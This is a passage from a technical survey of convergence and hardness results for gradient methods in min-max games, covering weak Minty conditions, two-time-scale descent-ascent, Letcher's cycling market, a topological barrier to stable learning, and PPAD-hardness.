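Long steps can get through the shield. *Solving Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Problems exhibiting Weak Minty Solutions* (2022) reports that on this game no method with a fixed step size of up to 1/L, about 0.08, converged to the LSSP. Two extragradient methods that adapt their steps to the local curvature did. One of them comes from Pethick, Latafat and colleagues (2023), in *Escaping limit cycles*. Their guarantee of global convergence requires a solution z\* that satisfies the weak Minty condition,

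(z − z\*)ᵀv(z) ≥ −½ρ|v(z)|² for every z,

with a limit on the constant ρ. A gradient step may then lead away from z\*, but only to a limited extent, which a long look-ahead can correct. *Universal Gradient Descent Ascent Method for Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization* (2022) takes a different route with a smoothed version of descent-ascent. It converged on four standard test games that violate the weak Minty condition, and no earlier first-order method had converged on all four.

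### Strong monotonicity

For plain gradient descent, a condition on the whole vector field excludes cycles. The field v is strongly monotone if there is a constant m > 0 such that, for all z and u,

(z − u)ᵀ(v(z) − v(u)) ≥ m|z − u|².

Let z\* be the stationary point, where v is zero. Then

½ · d|z − z\*|²/dt = −(z − z\*)ᵀ(v(z) − v(z\*)) ≤ −m|z − z\*|²,

so the distance to z\* shrinks at least as fast as e^(−mt) from every starting point. This is Rosen's argument with equal weights, and the constant m adds a rate. With finite steps, if v has Lipschitz constant K, each step multiplies the squared distance by at most 1 − 2ηm + η²K², which is below 1 when η < 2m/K².

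For a differentiable v, the condition means that every eigenvalue of the symmetric part S of J is at least m at every point. In a zero-sum game with equal learning rates, f must therefore be strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y. Mourrat's game satisfies neither this condition nor Rosen's weaker one, since either would make every trajectory converge.

### Why a faster maximiser helps

In games with the two-sided PL property, gradient descent-ascent converges globally if one player learns sufficiently faster than the other. Doan (2021), in *Convergence Rates of Two-Time-Scale Gradient Descent-Ascent Dynamics …*, proves this in continuous time by tracking two errors. Let g(x) be the largest value of f(x, y) over all y. The first error, V₁ = g(x) − min g, measures how far x is from the best first move. The second, V₂ = g(x) − f(x, y), measures how far y is from its best reply.

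If V₂ were always zero, x would simply descend g. Yang and colleagues show that g satisfies the PL condition with the same constant μₓ as f, so x would reach the minimum. In reality, x follows a gradient that is wrong by an amount that depends on V₂, and each move of x also changes the best reply that y is chasing. Let τ again be the ratio of y's learning rate to that of x, and let ℓ bound how strongly each player's parameters affect the other's gradient. Doan's estimates then give

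dV₁/dt ≤ −½|∇g|² + (ℓ²/μ_y)V₂,

dV₂/dt ≤ −2τμ_yV₂ + (5ℓ²/μ_y)V₂ + (3/2)|∇g|².

Only the term −2τμ_yV₂ grows with τ. With τ = 10ℓ²/μ_y², adding the first inequality to a tenth of the second gives

d(V₁ + V₂/10)/dt ≤ −0.35|∇g|² − (ℓ²/(2μ_y))V₂.

Both terms on the right are now negative unless the players have reached a solution. The PL condition for g then implies exponential convergence from every starting point, at a rate of at least μₓ/2. With equal learning rates, the harmful terms can cancel the progress over a full turn, as they do on Mourrat's loops.

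Fiez and Ratliff's threshold for the ratio τ applies only near an equilibrium. Doan's ratio works from every starting point, but it is much larger. In Mourrat's game, the equilibrium attracts nearby players at every ratio, but Doan's formula requires τ to be at least 10/γ², or about 156. The formula is only a sufficient condition, so a smaller ratio may be enough.

Yang and colleagues had already proved that alternating updates with finite steps converge when the learning rate for x is at most μ_y²/(18L²) times that for y, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the gradients. They also reported that the players sometimes failed to reach an equilibrium when the two rates were equal, even if both were small.

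Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, proves that a ratio of order (L/μ_y)² is necessary when only the maximising player has the PL property. Ha's basic example, with equal rates, has an attracting cycle:

f(u, a, b) = √2 uᵀa − |a|² − ½|R(a, b)|²,

where u is the minimising player's vector and the other player chooses a and b. The maximising player can always choose b so that R is zero, which gives g(u) = ½|u|², a function that gradient descent would minimise easily. Without the last term, the curvature in a would damp the motion and the players would converge. Ha designs R so that its gradient cancels this damping along a circular path and pulls nearby players towards it. With short enough steps, both simultaneous and alternating descent stay near the cycle, where |u| never falls below ½. Rescaling the variables turns this into a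 counterexample for larger ratios. It does not show that games with the two-sided property need such large ratios, because f is linear in u.

### General-sum games

The n-sided PL condition of Chao and Etesami requires each player's loss to satisfy the PL inequality in that player's own parameters. It guarantees that every stationary point is a Nash equilibrium, but it does not guarantee local convergence in general-sum games. The (1, 2, 2, 1) game, with losses ½x² + 2xy and ½y² + 2xy, satisfies the condition because each loss is strongly convex in its own player's parameter. Its only equilibrium is nevertheless a strict saddle.

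A game can also have several equilibria. If both players minimise (x − 1)²(y + 1)² + (x + 1)²(y − 1)², then (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (0, 0) are all Nash equilibria. The first two are global minima and attract nearby orbits, while the third is a strict saddle.

Chao and Etesami therefore add an assumption about the total gain

D(z) = Σ (fᵢ(z) − the lowest loss player i could reach by changing only its own parameters).

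D is never negative, and it is zero exactly at the Nash equilibria. Their assumption is equivalent to

Σ (∇ᵢD)ᵀ∇ᵢfᵢ ≥ (1 − κ) Σ |∇ᵢfᵢ|² for some κ < 1,

where ∇ᵢ denotes the gradient in player i's parameters and κ is now just a constant. When the players follow their own gradients, they then also reduce the total gain. If the losses also have Lipschitz gradients, D shrinks on average by at least a fixed percentage per step when a randomly chosen player updates at each step.

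Chao and Etesami state no such theorem for plain simultaneous descent, but it follows from the same assumption. Along the gradient dynamics,

dD/dt = −Σ (∇ᵢD)ᵀ∇ᵢfᵢ ≤ −(1 − κ)|v|² ≤ −2μ(1 − κ)D,

where the last step uses the PL inequalities and μ is the smallest of their constants. D therefore falls exponentially, and since |v|² is at most proportional to D, the players travel only a finite distance and converge to a Nash equilibrium. The gradient of D is Lipschitz too, so the argument also works for simultaneous descent with short enough steps.

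The extra assumption is restrictive. It would require κ = 2 in the (1, 2, 2, 1) game, but κ = ½ is enough if the interaction terms are ½xy instead of 2xy.

Where the assumption fails, Chao and Etesami modify the update. At each step, their algorithm compares the players' gradients with the gradient of D and adds a correction if necessary. In one case, the corrected step is gradient descent on D, which can converge to equilibria that repel ordinary gradient descent. In a test game whose only Nash equilibrium was a strict saddle, the modified method converged at an exponential rate from each starting point they tried, while the uncorrected random updates failed. Players who know only their own losses could not use the correction, because it requires derivatives of the other players' losses. It also requires an estimate of every player's best reply, which the algorithm computes with extra gradient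 steps.

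## Games with no stable point, or with a target that cannot be reached from everywhere

In Mourrat's game the players can circle an LSSP forever. Other games have no LSSP at all, in some cases because a player can keep lowering its loss by moving off to infinity. *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* (Letcher, 2020) constructs a two-player game with no LSSP in which both losses are coercive, meaning that they grow without bound in every direction. A single coercive loss always has a global minimum, but the only stationary point of this game is a strict maximum for both players.

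### Letcher's market

The losses are

f₁ = x⁶/6 − x²/2 + g(x, y) and f₂ = y⁶/6 − y²/2 − g(x, y),

with g(x, y) = xy + ¼(y⁴/(1 + x²) − x⁴/(1 + y²)).

Letcher calls games like this "markets" because each player has a private loss and the interactions between players are zero-sum. The sixth powers make each loss grow with the player's own number, and the fractions make it grow with the other player's number. The terms −x²/2 and −y²/2 put each player at a maximum of their loss at the origin. The term xy gives the players opposite incentives nearby, so that their gradients are not both zero anywhere else.

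To prove that there is no other stationary point, write out the game vector field:

v₁ = x⁵ − x + y − xy⁴/(2(1 + x²)²) − x³/(1 + y²),

v₂ = y⁵ − y − x − x⁴y/(2(1 + y²)²) − y³/(1 + x²).

Rotating the plane by 90 degrees maps stationary points to stationary points, so it is enough to check x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0. If y is positive, the terms after y⁵ − y in v₂ have a negative sum, so v₂ can be zero only if y is above 1. Further estimates show that y must also be below 1.5. But v₁ is positive for every x ≥ 0 when y is between 1 and 1.5, so y must be 0. Then v₂ = −x, so x must be 0 too.

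At the origin, J = [[−1, 1], [−1, −1]] has eigenvalues −1 ± i, so the origin repels in every direction. The gradient dynamics increase the distance to the origin within a radius of 1 (except at the origin) and decrease it beyond a radius of 2. By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, every trajectory that does not start at the origin therefore approaches a closed orbit between these two radii.

Any other algorithm has only four possible outcomes in this game:

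1. The players diverge, and both losses grow without bound.
2. They converge to the origin, where each player could lower its loss by moving its own number in either direction.
3. They converge to a point that isn't stationary, where at least one player could still lower its loss by following its gradient.
4. They stay in a bounded region and never converge.

### What this rules out

Letcher calls an algorithm reasonable if it stops only at stationary points and, with suitable settings, the set of starting points from which it converges to strict maxima has volume zero. An algorithm is global if, with suitable settings, it stays bounded and converges from every starting point in every game where the losses are coercive and analytic (equal to their power series near each point) and J is invertible at stationary points. Gradient descent is both reasonable and global when there is a single loss,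 but no algorithm can be both with two players, even if it uses second derivatives, earlier steps or both players' losses.

The only points that the theorem assumes an algorithm should avoid are strict maxima, where the symmetric part S of J is negative definite. At such a point, every eigenvalue of J has negative real part and every player's loss curves downwards in all of that player's own directions. This assumption is weak, since plain gradient descent already avoids strict saddles, which are much less obviously bad than strict maxima.

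Jin and colleagues' defence of non-Nash points doesn't help either. Neither player's gradient depends on the other's private loss, so the players move as they would in the zero-sum game f = x⁶/6 − x²/2 + g(x, y) − y⁶/6 + y²/2. At the origin, f has a maximum in x and a minimum in y, so the origin solves neither the game in which x moves first nor the one in which y does. The origin is also not attracting for any ratio of learning rates.

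One step of the argument also needs the algorithm's update to be continuous and not change over time. Otherwise, the algorithm can converge to a non-stationary point without violating the first requirement. For example, gradient descent with rapidly shrinking steps can stall at such a point, though this shouldn't count as success.

Letcher ran simultaneous descent, alternating descent, extragradient, consensus optimisation and several other methods on this market with a step size of 0.01. All 1,000 runs ended in cycles. Other settings can produce the other outcomes. Consensus optimisation adds the term γJᵀJ to J. Here that term is 2γ times the identity matrix, so the origin becomes attracting when γ is above ½, which is the second outcome. Extragradient can stabilise some repelling points, but it can't stabilise the origin at any step size.

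Zero-sum games can't be coercive, because when one loss goes to infinity the other goes to minus infinity. But Letcher proves a similar result for the zero-sum game

f = xy − ½(x² − y²) + ¼(x⁴ − y⁴),

where each player's loss still grows without bound in its own number. The origin is again the only stationary point, with the same J. The squared distance r² = x² + y² obeys

½ · d(r²)/dt = x² + y² − x⁴ − y⁴,

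which is positive for 0 < r < 1 and negative for r > √2. All the methods from the experiment almost surely stay bounded without converging if their steps are small enough.

Adding an LSSP doesn't restore the guarantee. Letcher changes the market inside a small disc around the origin so that J becomes [[1, 1], [−1, 1]] there. The origin is now an LSSP and still the only stationary point. The gradients outside the disc are unchanged, and in the original market a reasonable algorithm that starts at random rarely comes very close to the origin. It therefore rarely enters the disc if the disc is small enough, and shrinking the disc can make the chance of convergence arbitrarily small. The modified losses have a kink on the edge of the disc, so the game is not quite smooth.

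Convergence proofs for a single loss use the loss as a measure of progress, since it falls at every step. In 2019, Florian Schäfer and Anima Anandkumar asked what could take its place in a game. In this market, nothing can take its place for a reasonable algorithm that stays bounded. If some continuous function, bounded below, fell at every step except at fixed points, the players would have to approach a fixed point, and the only candidate is the strict maximum. Whether large GANs behave like this market remains open.

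### Equilibria on a bounded set

One might hope to avoid these problems by confining the players to a box. The usual method is projected gradient descent, which takes an ordinary step and then moves each number that has left the box back to the nearest permitted value. A point that this update leaves fixed is a first-order Nash equilibrium. If every number must lie between 0 and 1, the condition for a number s, with g the derivative of its owner's loss in s, is

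- g ≥ 0 if s = 0,
- g = 0 if 0 < s < 1,
- g ≤ 0 if s = 1.

At the edge of the box, the gradient doesn't have to be zero if a descent step would take the player outside. This condition doesn't depend on the step size and, as in the unconstrained case, doesn't ensure that a player is at a minimum.

Such an equilibrium always exists, because the projected update is a continuous map from the box to itself and, by Brouwer's theorem, every such map has a fixed point. But the fixed point need not attract. If we confine Letcher's zero-sum game to −2 ≤ x, y ≤ 2, for example, no point on the edge satisfies the condition, and the repelling origin is still the only equilibrium.

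At the edge, the eigenvalues of J no longer determine stability. Suppose a single player minimises x − x² on the interval from 0 to 1. The second derivative is −2 everywhere, so every stationary point would be unstable by the eigenvalue test. Yet x = 0 attracts every starting point below ½, because the slope is positive there (1 at x = 0) and descent moves the player down to the edge.

If every coordinate at the boundary has a nonzero derivative that pushes it outwards, those coordinates stay there under small disturbances, and one can apply the test to the rows and columns of J for the remaining coordinates. If any of these derivatives is zero, a small disturbance can determine whether the projection acts. The update then follows different formulas on different sides of the equilibrium, so no single Jacobian describes it.

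### A loop of equilibria

Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, use the edges of a box to build a different kind of obstacle. In their game, each player chooses three numbers between 0 and 1. Rewritten so that x minimises and y maximises, it is

f(x, y) = q(x) − ½|x − y|², with q(x) = x₂ + x₁x₃ − x₁x₂ − x₂x₃.

The maximising player does best by copying x exactly, so y = x at every equilibrium. The term ½|x − y|² then has zero gradient, and what remains is the condition that x be stationary for q on the cube. The equilibria are therefore pairs (z, z), where z is either the centre (½, ½, ½) or any point on the closed path

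(0,0,0) → (1,0,0) → (1,1,0) → (1,1,1) → (0,1,1) → (0,0,1) → (0,0,0).

This path follows six edges of the cube and misses two opposite corners. The value of q is 0 along the path, which is its minimum over the cube. It is 1 at the two missed corners and ¼ at the centre.

Soleymani and colleagues ask whether any learning rule can make the whole set of equilibria a stable global attractor. The rule must be continuous, so that nearby starting points have nearby successors, and it must leave every equilibrium fixed. The players must approach the set from every starting point, and if they start close to it they must stay close. These conditions imply that for any margin there is a number N such that after N steps the players are within that margin of the set, wherever they started.

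No such rule exists. Suppose we stretch a soap film across the loop, inside the box, and apply the rule N times to every point of the film. The edge stays where it is because it consists of equilibria, and the film doesn't tear because the rule is continuous. For large N, every point of the film must lie in either a thin tube around the loop or a small ball around the isolated point. Since the film is in one piece and its edge is in the tube, all of it must be in the tube. This is impossible, because a film whose edge runs once around a ring-shaped tube has to cover the hole in the middle.

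The same reasoning proves that one can't press a drumhead onto its rim without tearing it if the rim stays fixed. Soleymani and colleagues state the argument using cohomology, an algebraic way of counting holes. This version also covers higher-dimensional holes, which several copies of their game side by side produce.

A simpler argument would be enough for this game. The box is connected, so its image after N steps is also connected. But the image would have to contain both the loop and the isolated point and lie entirely close to those two sets, which is impossible because they are separate. The same argument applies to every game with two or more isolated equilibria. The loop is a second obstacle that would remain even without the isolated point.

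The barrier is therefore compatible with convergence from every starting point. Projected gradient descent on q alone, with short steps, converges from everywhere. Starting points on the diagonal between the two missed corners go to the centre, and all others go to the loop. The centre is a saddle, so players who start just off the diagonal leave its neighbourhood, but the closer they start to the diagonal, the longer they take to reach the loop, so no single N works for all of them. In Letcher's market, by contrast, the players don't converge at all.

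In the two-player game, the centre is also a strict saddle, with eigenvalues 1 ± i and (−1 ± √5)/2, where each of the last two has multiplicity two. Individual equilibria on the loop can also be unstable. For example, if the players start at x = (0.5, 0, 0) and y = (0.4, 0, 0), the gradient dynamics increase both x₁ and y₁ at the constant rate x₁ − y₁ = 0.1. Both players move along the edge until x₁ reaches 1, and then y₁ catches up, so they end at the corner (1, 0, 0), however small their initial difference.

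### How robust the barrier is, and how to escape it

Adding a small multiple of x₁ to q breaks the exact loop of equilibria. Two of the loop's edges gain a slope, and most of their points stop being equilibria. These points are still approximate equilibria, meaning that a projected step moves each player by at most ε. Soleymani and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to approximate equilibria.

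For small ε, the approximate equilibria of the original game include the loop and lie inside the tube and the ball, so the film argument still works. If a change to the game alters each player's gradient by at most δ, it alters the length of a projected step by at most ηδ. So for small δ and a suitable range of ε, the barrier still holds, and it holds for a set of quadratic zero-sum games with positive volume, not just for one choice of coefficients. But this version requires the rule to leave every approximate equilibrium fixed, and most of them are not fixed points of ordinary gradient descent.

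Soleymani and colleagues note that the theorem does not cover random rules, discontinuous rules, rules that move players along the set of equilibria, or rules that lead to one selected equilibrium. An extreme example of the last kind sends both players to (0, 0, 0) from everywhere. It is continuous and always reaches an equilibrium, but it doesn't leave the other equilibria fixed. Storing earlier steps does not exempt momentum and optimistic methods if the stored information ranges over a bounded set without holes and returns to the same resting value at every equilibrium.

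Like Letcher's result, the theorem also rules out a type of convergence proof, because no continuous function can be zero exactly on the equilibria and decrease at every step elsewhere. Gradient descent on q doesn't contradict this, since q is ¼ at the centre.

### How hard it is to find any equilibrium

In the game with the loop, (0, 0, 0) for both players is an equilibrium, so finding one takes no computation. In other games, finding any equilibrium is hard. Computer scientists measure this difficulty with the complexity class PPAD, which is defined by a search problem on an enormous graph. The graph consists of separate lines and loops, and a short program computes the neighbours of any node. Given one end of a line, the task is to find another end of a line. One must exist, but following the line could take exponentially many steps. PPAD contains all search problems that one can efficiently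 translate into this task.

A problem is PPAD-hard if it is at least as difficult as every problem in PPAD, and PPAD-complete if it also belongs to PPAD. Approximating the fixed points in Brouwer's theorem is PPAD-complete, and so is computing Nash equilibria in finite two-player general-sum games. A polynomial-time algorithm for either problem would yield one for every problem in PPAD.

*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) proves that finding an approximate first-order equilibrium of a zero-sum game is PPAD-complete if the constraints are coupled, meaning that one player's permitted choices depend on the other's. This holds even when the required precision is only polynomial in the number of dimensions d. At that precision, gradient descent finds approximate stationary points of a single function in polynomial time.

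They explain the difference with long paths along which the players take turns improving their own losses. When both minimise the same function, its value falls along the path and so measures their progress. In a zero-sum game the value goes up and down, so it may barely measure their progress, and the path can close into a cycle.

*Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) simplifies the proof and shows that the problem is PPAD-hard even for bilinear f when the players have different constraints. Both proofs depend on the coupling, which forces x and y to be nearly equal. The players then have to solve a variational inequality, which is the condition for a first-order equilibrium with an arbitrary vector field in place of v.

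Most applications have product constraints, such as a box, where the choices available to each player don't depend on the other's. One player may then want to imitate the other, but in a zero-sum game the other wants to escape. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) avoids this problem by combining two PPAD-hard problems. Its function encodes a logical circuit, in which the distance between certain parts of x and y represents a 0 or a 1. At any equilibrium, either the values are all consistent and solve the circuit problem, or x and y are nearly equal in a part where they should be far apart, and there they solve a variational inequality. Finding an equilibrium on a box is therefore PPAD-hard too.

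Two later results strengthen this one in different ways. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) considers algorithms that learn about f only by querying its values and gradients at chosen points. It shows that the number of queries must grow exponentially with d, even at polynomial precision and with unlimited computation between queries. This holds whether or not PPAD problems are easy.

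*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem remains PPAD-hard when f is quadratic, has no squared terms and has each variable in at most three terms. The difficulty here lies in the computation rather than in learning about f, because 2d + 1 gradients are enough to determine a quadratic function of 2d variables up to a constant.

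Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, independently proved the quadratic case at the same time. They also show that computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete when two teams of two players compete and teammates choose their strategies independently. In an earlier step, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games*, showed that finding an equilibrium with x = y in a symmetric quadratic problem is PPAD-complete.

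The table summarises how hard it is to find an approximate first-order equilibrium to precision ε.

| Function f | Constraints | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One function to minimise | product | polynomial in 1/ε |
| Convex-concave | product | polynomial in d and log(1/ε) |
| Nonconvex in x, concave in y | product | polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Nonconvex in x, concave in y | coupled | PPAD-complete |
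| Nonconvex in x, nonconcave in y | product | PPAD-complete, even for quadratic f |

The game with the loop belongs to the third row, because f is concave in y. The topological barrier can therefore occur in a class of games where finding an approximate equilibrium is tractable. PPAD-hardness implies that no method finds approximate equilibria in polynomial time in all quadratic zero-sum games on a box, unless every PPAD problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. Under the assumption that some PPAD problem has none, simultaneous gradient descent must cycle, diverge from equilibrium or take extremely long in some of these games. The hardness result doesn't rule out convergence in any particular game.

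Bernasconi and Castiglioni present this as a more fundamental reason than nonconvexity that GANs are hard to train. That claim goes further than the theorem, which concerns the worst case. The hard games encode logical circuits, and nobody has shown that GANs resemble these games. It also remains open how hard the problem is for teams with a fixed number of players when the required precision stays constant as the game grows.
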